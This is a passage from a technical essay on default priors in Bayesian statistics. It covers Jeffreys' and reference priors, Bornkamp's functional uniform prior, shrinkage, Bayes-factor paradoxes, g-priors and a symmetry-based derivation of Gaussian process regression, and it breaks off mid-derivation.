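Repeating a measurement at the same x doesn't change the Jeffreys prior, because it multiplies the information by a constant, but adding a measurement at a different x does. Someone who uses Jeffreys' rule to choose a prior for a measurement at x = 1, and later updates on a second measurement at x = 0.1, will get a different posterior from someone who applies the rule to both measurements at once. Bornkamp points out that this causes trouble in clinical trials where doctors choose each new patient's dose based on earlier results.

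In Kass and Wasserman's coin example, Jeffreys' prior for a fixed number of tosses differs from the one for tossing until a head appears, even when both experiments produce the same results. This violates the likelihood principle, which requires the same conclusions when the likelihoods are proportional. They mention the possible defence that the choice of design may itself be informative. Someone who measures only at x = 10 presumably expects the curve to be above zero there. But that is a judgement about the experimenter, and would justify 10⁻²⁰ only if the experimenter were almost never wrong.

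Bornkamp also argues that Jeffreys' prior can't help to choose the measurement points, since it depends on them. *Optimal designs for nonlinear regression models with respect to non-informative priors* (2013) does calculate designs with it, but even the number of points can depend on the prior used. In one example, Jeffreys' prior leads to three points, while a uniform prior and a reference prior each lead to four.

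### Unknown noise and too many parameters

Jeffreys' rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. In a linear model with p coefficients and unknown noise standard deviation σ, that determinant is proportional to σ^(−2p−2), so the rule gives the prior 1/σ^(p+1), which Jeffreys rejected. With this prior, the posterior for the coefficients has n degrees of freedom instead of n − p.

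Moran, Ročková and George (2018), in *Variance prior forms for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection*, interpret the extra powers of σ as imaginary data. Given the coefficients, the prior acts like p earlier observations with no scatter. Under Jeffreys' rule, the posterior mean of the noise variance is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, while under the prior 1/σ the divisor is n − p − 2. With 100 measurements and 90 coefficients, the squared residuals add up to about 10σ² on average. Jeffreys' rule then typically gives an estimate of about a tenth of the true variance, while the prior 1/σ gives 1.25 times the true variance.

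Failures can be more severe in nonlinear models. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) fit averages of several exponential curves to measurements at 26 times between 1 and 5, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Jeffreys' prior gives a reasonable fit when there are three unknown decay rates, but with 26 unknown rates and the same data, it pulls the fit more than 20 standard deviations from the best-fitting curve, or about four per measurement.

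This happens because the data can determine only a few combinations of the 26 rates. The other combinations barely alter the predictions, but they still contribute to the volume that Jeffreys' rule measures. The prior therefore concentrates on the curves with the most room for undetectable changes.

### Reference priors

The usual fix is the reference prior, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979. In *The formal definition of reference priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) describe its aim as giving the data as much influence on the posterior as possible, relative to the prior. The reference prior does this by maximizing the expected information gain, which is the average distance from prior to posterior, in the limit of infinitely many repetitions of the experiment. For a well-behaved model with one parameter, it is Jeffreys' prior.

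When a model has several parameters, the analyst has to rank them by importance. In the simplest case, there is one quantity of interest. The analyst holds it fixed, finds the reference prior for the other parameters, averages them out of the likelihood, and then finds the reference prior for the quantity of interest in the remaining model. For a normal mean and standard deviation, this again gives 1/σ and restores the lost degree of freedom.

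However, different orderings of the parameters can give different priors for the same model and data. In *Overall Objective Priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) look for a single prior that works for every quantity at once, but they find a common reference prior only in special cases and otherwise settle for compromises. They know of no problem with several parameters in which they would recommend Jeffreys' rule. For example, when three observations fall into two of 1,000 categories, the rule gives those two categories a combined probability of only 0.8%.

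Reference priors also depend on the design, because the information gain is averaged over data the experiment might produce. *Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that such priors often give excellent answers but objects to presenting them as objective descriptions of ignorance.

Abbott and Machta also maximise expected information, but for the amount of data the experimenter will collect rather than for unlimited data. Their prior barely changes when they add decay rates that the data can't determine, and it avoids the bias. But it is usually concentrated on separate points, and it changes with the number of measurements.

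### Equal weight on equally different curves

Bornkamp keeps the geometry of Jeffreys' rule but measures distance between the curves themselves, over a whole range of inputs:

distance² = ∫ ( f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′) )² dx

The construction works by packing. Choose a small distance ε and fit in as many curves as possible that are all at least ε apart. Give each of them equal probability, then let ε shrink to zero. With one parameter, the resulting density is

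p(θ) ∝ √( ∫ (df/dθ)² dx )

Bornkamp calls this a functional uniform prior. Like Jeffreys' prior, it is invariant under relabelling because the chain rule gives a factor of |dθ/dφ|. For normal noise, Jeffreys' prior is the special case in which a sum over the measurement points replaces the integral. In a linear model the derivatives don't depend on the coefficients, so the functional uniform prior is flat.

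In Bornkamp's exponential example, the median curve under the functional uniform prior falls to half its height at about x = 3.9, compared with 0.28 under the flat prior on θ. The choice of prior also affects where to measure. The design calculated from the flat prior puts 96% of the measurements at x = 0.38 and is efficient only for curves with θ above about 0.7. The design calculated from the functional uniform prior puts 19% at x = 0.54, 30% at x = 2.35 and 51% at x = 10.

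Bornkamp's medical example is a trial of a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, with 369 patients and doses from 0 to 4. The model is

effect = θ₀ + θ₁x/(θ₂ + x)

where θ₂ is the dose that gives half the maximum effect. When θ₂ is above about 3, the curve is almost straight over these doses. A flat prior on θ₂ from 0.004 to 6 gives such curves half the probability, while the functional uniform prior for the shape x/(θ₂ + x) gives them 16%. Despite the large sample, the posterior from the flat prior still leaned towards straight curves and fitted worse at every dose.

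Bornkamp then ran 1,000 simulated trials for each of several true curves, with 20 patients at each of five doses and a yes-or-no response. The fitted model was θ₀ + θ₁x^θ₂. These are the results when the true curve was a straight line:

| Prior | Average error of the fitted curve | How often 90% intervals contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the parameters | 0.082 | 82% |
| Jeffreys' | 0.058 | 90% |
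| Functional uniform | 0.060 | 89% |

Both invariant priors clearly outperform the flat one, and they perform about equally well. Bornkamp's is more practical because a researcher can specify it before deciding where to measure. *Shrinkage estimation for dose-response modeling in phase II trials with multiple schedules* (2020) uses it this way, calculating it from a grid of possible doses and then replacing it with a log-normal approximation that takes less computation.

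### The choice moves to the axes

Bornkamp doesn't call the prior uninformative in general, because someone has to choose the distance. The exponential curve shows how much depends on that choice. Its derivative with respect to θ is −x·exp(−θx). Measuring distance over all positive x gives

∫ x² exp(−2θx) dx = 1/(4θ³), so p(θ) ∝ θ^(−3/2)

If the analyst plots x on a logarithmic axis and gives equal lengths of that axis equal weight, d(log x) = dx/x replaces dx:

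∫ x² exp(−2θx) dx/x = 1/(4θ²), so p(θ) ∝ 1/θ

Other scales lead to other powers, and changing the vertical axis matters too. The logarithm of the curve's height is −θx, so measuring distance between logarithms over any fixed range of x brings back the flat prior on θ. The probabilities below restrict θ to values between 0.01 and 100:

| Distance between curves | Density of θ | Probability that the curve is below 0.01 at x = 1 |
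|---|---|---|
| Heights, with equal weight along x² | θ^(−2), flat on the half-life | 0.2% |
| Heights, with equal weight along x | θ^(−3/2) | 3.7% |
| Heights, with equal weight along log x | 1/θ | 33% |
| Logarithms of heights | constant | 95% |

Without limits on θ, all four priors are improper, and so are the posteriors they give from noisy data. Restricting x to a finite range makes Bornkamp's prior proper, but its probabilities then depend on the range. The probability of the steep fall is 35% if distance is measured over x from 0 to 1, 11% over 0 to 10, and 3.5% over 0 to 100.

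The analyst now makes an arbitrary choice about the axes of the graph instead of about θ. That can be an improvement, because a doctor planning a trial may know which doses matter and have no view about θ₂. In the bowel study, the range from 0 to 4 came from the trial itself. When no range or scale stands out, the analyst must again choose one arbitrarily, as with the input coordinates in priors over random functions.

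Bornkamp adds that a uniform prior over shapes may be a bad choice for very flexible models. If a model can produce virtually any continuous function, this prior gives weight to many implausible ones, so he suggests concentrating the prior on smooth functions.

### Sign and size

The proof that Jeffreys' rule is invariant requires a smooth relabelling of the parameters. Researchers often want to know whether an effect is positive or negative and how large it is, so it is natural to describe a regression coefficient β by its sign and absolute value. Together these contain the same information as β, but this relabelling fails the proof's condition because the sign can't vary smoothly.

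van Zwet (2018), in *A default prior for regression coefficients*, considers an estimate b that is normal around β with a known standard error. Applied to β, Jeffreys' rule gives a flat prior. Applied to the absolute value, with probability 1/2 on each sign, it gives something else. The estimate now comes from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at |β| and −|β|. When |β| is zero, a small change in it moves the two centres apart symmetrically and has no first-order effect on the probability of any estimate. The Fisher information there is zero, and so is the prior density. The density rises as |β| grows and levels off after a few standard errors. Two analysts who both follow Jeffreys' rule therefore disagree about small effects, although each could translate the other's parameters without losing anything.

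The flat prior on β isn't neutral about the sign either. After an estimate 1.96 standard errors above zero, it gives a 97.5% probability that the effect is positive. No symmetric prior with a single peak at zero can give a higher probability. Van Zwet instead proposes a normal prior centred at zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. Before the data arrive, the posterior probability of a positive effect is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With this prior, the same estimate gives a 92% probability of a positive effect, and the posterior mean is half the estimate. The prior applies indifference to yet another quantity, and it becomes narrower as the sample grows.

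## Flat priors with many coefficients or several models

Even when everyone agrees on how to parameterize a model, a flat prior can give misleading results if the model has many coefficients, especially more coefficients than measurements, or if an analyst wants to compare models. Flat priors on scales, such as the spread of a group of coefficients, cause separate problems.

### Large effects by default

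Suppose an analyst spreads probability evenly over a ball centred on zero in the space of ten coefficients. Halving the radius of a ball in p dimensions divides its volume by 2^p, so only 1/1024 of the prior probability lies within half the radius, compared with a half for a single coefficient. In general, a flat density on p coefficients gives the length r of the coefficient vector a density proportional to r^(p−1), which favours large effects.

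To see how this affects the posterior, suppose the estimates X₁, …, Xₚ equal the true coefficients θ₁, …, θₚ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. This describes a regression with uncorrelated inputs, where each coefficient is measured in units of its standard error. Under a flat prior, the posterior for θᵢ is normal with mean Xᵢ and variance 1.

Now suppose the analyst wants to estimate the total size of the effects, Σθᵢ². The noise adds 1 to each Xᵢ² on average, so ΣXᵢ² is too large by p on average. An unbiased estimate would subtract p, but the posterior mean is ΣXᵢ² + p, which is too large by 2p on average. With 100 coefficients whose squares sum to 100, a typical posterior has a mean of about 300 and a standard deviation of about 32. Kass and Wasserman cite Charles Stein's proof that the chance that a one-sided interval for the sum contains the true value falls to zero as coefficients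 are added, unless the true sum grows very fast.

Robert and Rousseau describe a prior that behaves well here. It is uniform over the directions of the coefficient vector and has density 1/√ψ for ψ = Σθᵢ²/p. A change of variables shows that it is flat on the vector's length, so it applies indifference to the length instead of the coefficients. But Kass and Wasserman, drawing on work by Bradley Efron, warn that a prior that works for the sum of squares may still overwhelm the data for another quantity, such as the largest coefficient.

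### Stein's result

The flat prior also gives poor estimates of the coefficients themselves, if we judge them by their total squared error. The posterior mean Xᵢ has an expected total error of p, whatever the true coefficients are. In 1956 Stein proved that, with three or more coefficients, some other estimator has a lower expected error for every possible set of true values. The best-known example, which he published with Willard James in 1961, is

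estimate of θᵢ = (1 − (p − 2)/S) · Xᵢ, where S = ΣXⱼ²

Expanding its squared error gives three terms:

p − 2(p − 2) · average of Σ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/S + (p − 2)² · average of 1/S

For normal noise, integration by parts turns the average of (Xᵢ − θᵢ)g(X) into the average of the derivative of g with respect to Xᵢ. Here g is Xᵢ/S, and the derivatives sum to p/S − 2S/S² = (p − 2)/S. So

expected error = p − (p − 2)² · average of 1/S

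which is always below p. If all the true coefficients are zero, the average of 1/S is 1/(p − 2) and the expected error is 2. For ten coefficients, that compares with 10 under the flat prior. The advantage shrinks as the effects grow: the expected error is 6.2 when the squares of the true coefficients sum to 10, and 9.4 when they sum to 100.

The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of one unusually large coefficient can get worse. Shrinking towards any point chosen in advance, not just zero, beats the flat prior, but the gain is large only if that point is near the true coefficients.

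The formula can be read as an estimate of a Bayesian posterior mean. If the coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance a, the posterior mean is (1 − 1/(1 + a))Xᵢ, and (p − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + a). The James–Stein estimator therefore uses all the coefficients to estimate how wide the prior should be. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) applies a version that sets the multiplier to zero whenever it would be negative to experiments with several treatment groups. The shrinkage disappears as the groups get larger.

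### More coefficients than measurements

A flat prior makes predictions much less accurate well before the coefficients outnumber the measurements. With n measurements, p independent normal inputs and noise variance σ², fitting the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error of a prediction. For 100 measurements, this is 0.11σ² with 10 coefficients and 10σ² with 90.

Once p exceeds n, the analyst can change the coefficients in some directions without changing any fitted value. The likelihood is constant along those directions, so the posterior under a flat prior has an infinite total. *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) points out that a normal prior avoids the condition that the flat prior needs. If every coefficient has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², the posterior mean is

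(XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

which is the estimate from ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients. As τ grows, the penalty vanishes. When exact fits exist, the posterior mean approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm fit. The posterior variance settles down in the directions that the data determine, but in the free directions it stays at τ² and so grows without limit.

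The minimum-norm fit depends on the units of the inputs, although it can look like the answer a flat prior would have given. Suppose a line a + bx has one measurement, y = 3 at x = 2. The minimum-norm fit is 0.6 + 1.2x. If x is recorded in units a tenth the size, the measurement is at x = 20, and the intercept of the minimum-norm fit falls from 0.6 to 0.0075. At twice the measured input, the two fits predict 5.4 and 5.99. A flat prior stays flat under this change of units, but ever wider normal priors lead to a different line in each set of units.

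The posterior at least shows how little information the data provide. With the original units and τ = 100, the standard deviation of the height at x = 0 is about 89. Reporting only the minimum-norm fit omits this uncertainty.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) show in *Limits To (Machine) Learning* that poor predictions from such a fit are weak evidence that the inputs don't matter. They derive a lower bound on the error from fitting noise. For ridge regression, this bound depends only on the noise variance, the inputs and the penalty. It rises as the penalty falls, and it can be very large when p exceeds n. In their data on US market returns, the fitted models predict worse than a constant forecast of zero, yet the bound implies that at least 20% of the variance is predictable in principle.

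### Comparing models

The width of a prior matters far more when the question is whether a coefficient belongs in the model. Bayesians answer this question with a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities two models assigned to the data before anyone saw the data. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

Take a single slope and measure everything in units of its standard error, so that the estimate is z. If there is no slope, z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If there is a slope, and its prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, then z is the sum of the slope and the noise, and is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + τ². Dividing the first density by the second gives

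Bayes factor for no slope = √(1 + τ²) · exp( −(z²/2) · τ²/(1 + τ²) )

For an estimate three standard errors from zero, and even prior odds, the results are:

| Prior width τ | Bayes factor for no slope | Posterior probability of no slope | Posterior mean of the slope, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 13% | 1.50 |
| 2.8 | 0.055 | 5% | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 10% | 2.97 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 53% | 3.00 |
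| 1000 | 11 | 92% | 3.00 |

As the prior widens beyond about 10, the estimate of the slope hardly changes, but the probability that there is no slope rises from 10% to 92%. A wide prior puts most of its weight on slopes so large that they would have produced an estimate much further from zero than 3. The model with a slope therefore assigns the observed data a low probability. *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026) calls vague priors weakly informative about the parameters within a model but informative about the choice between models.

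M. S. Bartlett pointed out this effect in 1957, in a comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley. Sosa and colleagues explain that the order of the limits matters. For any fixed prior width, a large enough estimate makes the evidence for a slope arbitrarily strong, but for any fixed estimate, widening the prior eventually makes the evidence favour no slope. At τ = 1000, the estimate must exceed 3.7 standard errors to favour a slope. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that the result is paradoxical only for someone who accepts the "commonly-made fallacy" that a diffuse prior represents a lack of knowledge.

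Lindley's paradox follows from the same formula. If the prior has a fixed width in the original units, collecting more data shrinks the standard error, so τ grows as √n. Suppose the prior is as wide as the standard error from one measurement. An estimate three standard errors from zero then gives a factor of 1.1 in favor of no slope with 10,000 measurements and 11 with a million, although a conventional test rejects "no slope" in both cases (p = 0.003). *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) describes Bartlett's paradox as the more serious practical problem, because a test based on a diffuse prior may almost never detect a real effect.

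A Bayes factor comparing regressions with and without a slope has no definite value if the slope's prior is improper. The constant in a flat density cancels when the analyst estimates the slope, but in this comparison it appears in only one model. Setting the constant to 1 makes the Bayes factor depend on the units. If a slope of weight on height has an estimate of 3 kg per metre and a standard error of 1, the Bayes factor for the model without a slope is 0.0044. In kg per millimetre, the standard error is 0.001 and the factor is 4.4. Robert and Rousseau note that an improper prior remains usable for a parameter that means the same thing in both models, such as the noise variance, because the constant then appears in both models and cancels.

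Indifference is also ambiguous when it sets the prior odds between models. Kass and Wasserman report that Jeffreys usually gave two competing hypotheses equal probability by the principle of insufficient reason. With 30 candidate inputs, though, there are about a billion possible models, one for each subset of the inputs. Equal weight on every subset gives models with five inputs or fewer a total probability of only 0.016%. They get 19% if every number of inputs has equal weight, divided equally among the subsets of that size. Carnap's choice between equal weight on sequences of tosses and equal weight on numbers of heads has the same structure.

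### Zellner's g-prior and its mixtures

Jeffreys didn't use flat priors for testing. To test whether a normal mean was zero, he used a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, scaled to the noise. According to Kass and Wasserman, he reasoned that if the measurements had no scatter and their average wasn't zero, the evidence against a zero mean should be infinite, and a prior with thin tails doesn't allow that.

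For regression, Arnold Zellner proposed the g-prior in 1986. Given the noise level, the coefficients are normal with mean zero and covariance

g · σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹

This is g times the covariance of the least-squares estimates, so the prior adjusts automatically when an input's units change. For a single slope, its standard deviation is √g standard errors. Robert and Rousseau use g = n, which makes the prior about as informative as one observation. With 100 measurements, τ is 10, and an estimate of three standard errors gives a Bayes factor of 0.12 for no slope. In their example, a regression on processionary caterpillar data with ten inputs, the Bayes factors favour keeping four of the inputs, by between 2.5 and 7.1 to 1.

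The covariance formula requires XᵀX to be invertible, so the prior doesn't exist in this form when coefficients outnumber measurements. It also depends on where the measurements are, as Jeffreys' rule does for curves. A fixed g has a further flaw, which Feng Liang and colleagues analysed in 2008. As the fit of a model with p inputs and an intercept becomes perfect, its Bayes factor against the model with no inputs approaches

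(1 + g)^((n − p − 1)/2)

and goes no higher. With five measurements, two inputs and g = 5, even a perfect fit can't give odds better than 6 to 1.

Liang and colleagues instead put a prior on g, so that the data can influence it. One of their priors is flat on g/(1 + g), the factor by which the g-prior multiplies the least-squares estimates. This prior applies indifference to the amount of shrinkage. With it, the evidence from a perfect fit becomes unlimited in this example.

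When all the coefficients share a single g, very large effects can still push g up and make the prior so wide for the remaining coefficients that the comparison favours dropping them even when they matter. *Dirichlet process mixtures of block g priors for model selection and prediction* (2024) lets groups of coefficients have their own values of g and learns the grouping from the data. It proves that this removes the problem when the inputs are uncorrelated.

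*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* instead widens the priors of both models together, at rates that depend on how many parameters each model has, so that the diverging terms cancel. The g-prior remains common. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) lists it among the standard priors for coefficients, but defaults to a fractional prior, which uses a small share of the likelihood to make an improper prior proper.

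### Improper priors on scales

Many regression models include a parameter for a scale, such as the rate of a process or the spread of a group of coefficients. In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that an improper prior can make two apparently correct calculations disagree, which they called a marginalisation paradox. In the example that Kass and Wasserman repeat, there are n waiting times. The first k average 1/η and the rest average 1/(cη), where c is known and k and η are not. Define

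Dₖ = (sum of the first k waits) + c · (sum of the rest)

With a flat prior on η, integrating η out of the likelihood gives

posterior of k ∝ (prior of k) · c^(n−k) / Dₖ^(n+1)

This depends only on the ratios between the waits, and the distribution of those ratios doesn't involve η. So an analyst who knows only the ratios should be able to reach the same answer. But Bayes' rule applied to the ratios gives Dₖ^n in the denominator instead of Dₖ^(n+1), and no prior on k can remove this difference for all data.

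Suppose three waits are in the ratio 10 : 1 : 1, c is 10, and k is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The first calculation gives a 71% probability that the change came after the first wait, and the second gives 77%. Proper priors never produce this conflict. In this example, a prior flat on log η also removes it.

The logarithmic prior causes a different problem when the scale is the spread of a set of coefficients. Suppose each of several groups has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Noisy data never rule out τ = 0, where all the groups share one mean, so the likelihood stays positive there. A prior proportional to 1/τ has an infinite total near zero, and so does the posterior. The same prior works for the noise level because the data rule out zero noise unless the model can fit every measurement exactly.

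A flat prior on the standard deviation τ avoids the difficulty at zero, but the analyst could equally well choose a flat prior on the variance τ². The implied density on τ is then zero at τ = 0, which discourages strong shrinkage. *Variance or Standard Deviation?* (2026) compares the two priors in models with many coefficients and weak effects. The flat prior on τ has the lower squared-error risk, by one unit in the limit.

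Flat priors can also fail for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions in which the heights at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The covariance between two heights usually depends on a length scale ℓ, the distance over which heights stay similar. In 2001 James Berger, Victor De Oliveira and Bruno Sansó showed that a flat prior on the length scale typically gives an improper posterior, as does one version of Jeffreys' rule.

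The exponential covariance, v · exp(−d/ℓ) for inputs a distance d apart, shows why. When the length scale ℓ is large, the difference between two heights has a variance of about 2vd/ℓ. If the average height is also unknown, the data constrain only the ratio v/ℓ, so ℓ = 1,000 with v = 1,000 fits about as well as ℓ = 1,000,000 with v = 1,000,000. When v is integrated out under the usual prior proportional to 1/v, the likelihood levels off at a positive value as ℓ grows, so its integral under a flat prior on ℓ is infinite.

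An upper limit on ℓ makes the total finite, but if the limit is very high, nearly all the posterior probability lies at length scales too long for the data to tell apart. Berger, De Oliveira and Sansó recommended a reference prior, which gives a proper posterior. Covariances with no length scale need no prior on ℓ.

### Default priors that use outside knowledge

Many statisticians have responded by giving up on ignorance as the goal and using weakly informative priors, which are proper distributions wide enough to allow any plausible effect but narrow enough to give absurd ones little probability. In a clinical trial, flat priors on the response rates of the treated and untreated groups give a 64% probability to a difference of more than 20 percentage points. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes these priors as far too diffuse, because real treatments rarely have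 such large effects.

*Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis* (2026) describes a typical default in survival analysis software, a normal prior with standard deviation 2 on each coefficient after rescaling the inputs to a common spread. In a proportional hazards model, this prior gives a 95% probability that a one-standard-deviation change in an input multiplies the risk by between about 1/50 and 50. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 gives more precise estimates but a greater chance that the prior conflicts with the data, so the package's description suggests comparing several widths.

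For logistic regression, *Progression to the mean* discusses the log-F prior:

p(β) ∝ e^(mβ/2) / (1 + e^β)^m

A larger m in the log-F prior means stronger shrinkage. The 95% range for the odds ratio is 1/648 to 648 when m = 1, 1/39 to 39 when m = 2, and 1/7.1 to 7.1 when m = 5. An analyst can apply the prior in ordinary software by adding two artificial observations with opposite outcomes, each with weight m/2. A flat prior on a probability implies a log-F prior with m = 2 on its log odds, so a prior can be flat on one scale and weakly informative on another.

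Other researchers calibrate the prior's width on past studies. Van Zwet, who proposed a normal prior with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, checked it against 576 p-values from 50 articles in MEDLINE, a database of medical research. To reduce distortion from selection, he used p-values from the single-input regressions that researchers often run before deciding which inputs to keep. The best-fitting normal prior had a standard deviation of 1.28 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 1.12 to 1.42. He excluded p-values below 0.001, and he doesn't recommend his prior when a p-value is that small or for intercepts.

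A much larger collection, of estimates from 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews, supports the same conclusion. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed it in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*. They subtracted the known noise from the spread of the estimates and found that the median true effect was only 0.84 standard errors, which gives a trial a 13% chance of a significant result. They expect an estimate that is only just significant to be about 1.7 times the true effect. These figures count against the flat prior, under which the posterior mean equals the estimate.

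Published results could be a biased sample. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the Cochrane data with a method that allows for selective reporting, and found the data consistent with limited publication bias.

The choice of past studies matters, however. van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, applied the method to 86 replications of psychology experiments and to 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 drug trials. The table gives the results for an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero:

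| Prior | Posterior mean as a share of the estimate | Probability that the estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 2.5% |
| Normal, standard deviation equal to the standard error | 50% | 8% |
| Psychology replications | 59% | 9% |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 87% | 3% |
| Cochrane trials of all kinds | 63% | 7% |

Van Zwet and Gelman base part of the prior on symmetry. They require that the conclusions stay the same when the units change or the labels of two groups are swapped. This implies that the ratio of the true effect to its standard error is independent of the standard error and symmetric around zero. Symmetry doesn't determine the width of that ratio's distribution, so they estimate the width from the past studies. A broader collection of studies needn't produce a wider prior, because the added studies may mostly have small effects.

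A normal prior scaled by the standard error shrinks every estimate by the same factor, even one based on a million measurements. Heavier tails reduce this problem. With the distribution fitted to the Cochrane trials, an estimate ten standard errors from zero keeps 97% of its size.

Van Zwet and colleagues acknowledge that both Bayesians and their critics may refuse to treat a new trial as interchangeable with tens of thousands of others. A psychologist who runs a large, carefully planned experiment could argue that it belongs with the phase 3 trials, in which case the estimate would shrink to 87% of its original size instead of 59%. The detective faced a similar choice between grouping the suspects by job and by place of work, but the researcher can defend a grouping with evidence about the studies in it.

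When a study contains many similar coefficients, the analyst can instead estimate the prior from the study's data, as the James–Stein estimator does. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) recommends this kind of shrinkage for estimating a treatment's effects in different groups of patients. It finds the results typically more realistic than separate estimates for each group or one estimate for everyone. Where a few groups respond very differently from the rest, the regularised horseshoe, a prior that shrinks small effects strongly and large ones little, appeared better suited than a normal prior. The analyst still has to choose a prior for the amount of shrinkage, and the paper recommends more research on how to choose it.

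## Deriving a prior over functions from symmetry

A flat prior on parameters requires choosing a family of curves, and giving every function equal weight makes learning impossible. Symmetry offers an alternative to both by extending Jaynes's indifference between equivalent problems to functions. Analysts who know equally little then use the same prior, even if they measure the inputs from different origins, along different axes or in different units.

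### Why no uniform prior over functions exists

On the real line, an interval keeps its length when it moves, so length can serve as a uniform measure. A uniform measure over functions would similarly give a set of functions the same size after we add a fixed function to every member. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) cites a theorem of Gelfand and Vilenkin that rules out any useful measure of this kind on an infinite-dimensional space.

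If shifting a set of functions leaves its size unchanged, no ball of functions can have a finite, positive size. Take functions on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the distance between f and g be the square root of ∫(f − g)² dx. The waves sin(πx)/√2, sin(2πx)/√2, sin(3πx)/√2, … all lie at distance 1/2 from the zero function and about 0.71 from each other. Balls of radius 1/4 around them therefore don't overlap, and infinitely many fit inside the ball of radius 1 around zero. These small balls are shifted copies of each other, so they all have the same size. If that size is positive, the large ball has infinite size. If it is zero, the whole space has size zero, because countably many small balls cover it. The same reasoning applies at every radius. A flat prior on the coefficients of a line at least gives finite weight to any bounded set of coefficients.

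Benning adds that it would be odd to want this symmetry, because adding an arbitrarily rough function to f changes f completely, whereas moving the origin of the inputs or rotating their axes preserves its shape.

### From symmetries to a predictor

Bakhvalov starts from three postulates about the prior:

1. It stays the same when someone shifts or rotates the input axes.
2. It stays the same when s·f(x/s) replaces f(x), a change that stretches each function by the same factor s horizontally and vertically.
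3. It is a Gaussian process with mean zero.

The kernel, which is the covariance between the heights at two inputs, completely describes such a process. The covariance can't change when both inputs move together, by the first postulate, so it depends only on the distance between them. This makes the process stationary and isotropic.

The third postulate differs from the others because being Gaussian is not a symmetry. Bakhvalov justifies it by noting that the normal distribution has the most entropy for a given variance. Benning gives another argument, starting from independent noise at every point. Such noise is too irregular to integrate, so he assigns a random amount W(A) directly to each region A. The amounts for separate regions are independent and add up when the regions are joined, and the amounts for regions of equal volume have the same distribution. Any region can be divided into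 n parts of equal volume, so for every n, its amount must be a sum of n independent amounts with the same distribution. Normal distributions have this property, but so do others, including the Poisson. If the inputs lie on a line and the running total must also be continuous, only normal distributions remain.

The first and third postulates are enough to produce a prediction formula. For a single input, Bakhvalov derives it as follows:

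1. Write the random function as a sum of waves, f(x) = Σⱼ √(Sⱼ dω) · (vⱼ cos ωⱼx − wⱼ sin ωⱼx). The vⱼ and wⱼ are independent normal variables with variance 1, and Sⱼ is the spectral density at frequency ωⱼ. The kernel at distance τ is then k(τ) = Σⱼ Sⱼ cos(ωⱼτ) dω.
2. Multiply the prior by the likelihood. The most probable function minimises ½Σⱼ(vⱼ² + wⱼ²) + Σᵢuᵢ²/2σ², subject to f(xᵢ) + uᵢ = yᵢ for every measurement.
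3. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ for each measurement and set the derivatives to zero. This gives vⱼ = √(Sⱼ dω) · Σᵢ λᵢ cos(ωⱼxᵢ), a matching formula for wⱼ, and uᵢ = σ²λᵢ.
4. Substitute these back into the sum of waves. The sines and cosines combine into the kernel.

The result is

f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ k(xᵢ − x), with λ = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs. The prediction is a sum of copies of the kernel, one centred on each measurement. Machine-learning researchers know this calculation as Gaussian process regression, or as kernel ridge regression. The posterior is normal, so its most probable function is also its mean. Unser (2026), in *Variational Splines and Generalized Gaussian Processes*, gives the posterior variance in a form that reduces here to

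k(0) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ

where kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each observed input. The measured heights don't appear in this formula. With a fixed kernel, the error bars therefore depend on where the measurements are, and wildly scattered outputs don't widen them.

### How the scale symmetry fixes the kernel

Any stationary, isotropic kernel can go into that formula. Bakhvalov uses the second postulate to choose one. Stretching a function by s turns a wave of frequency ω into a wave of frequency ω/s that is s times as tall. If the prior is the same before and after, then with n inputs

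S(ω/s) = s^(n+2) · S(ω), so S(ω) ∝ ‖ω‖^(−(n+2))

Two of the n + 2 powers of s come from the height, because variance grows with its square. The other n come from squeezing the n frequency axes. If the height grew by s^H instead of s, the exponent would be −(n + 2H). Bakhvalov's postulate thus sets the smoothness exponent H to 1, but whether indifference requires that value is open to dispute.

To find the kernel, he first shows that slicing the random function along a flat section gives the same kind of function with one input fewer. It is therefore enough to solve the problem for one input, where the kernel is

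k(τ) = ∫ cos(ωτ)/ω³ dω

over all positive frequencies. This integral is infinite, because the longest waves have unlimited variance. Bakhvalov removes all frequencies below a small cut-off ω₀ and integrates by parts twice. Dropping an overall factor of 1/2, which he can do because only the ratio of the kernel to the noise variance affects the fit, he obtains

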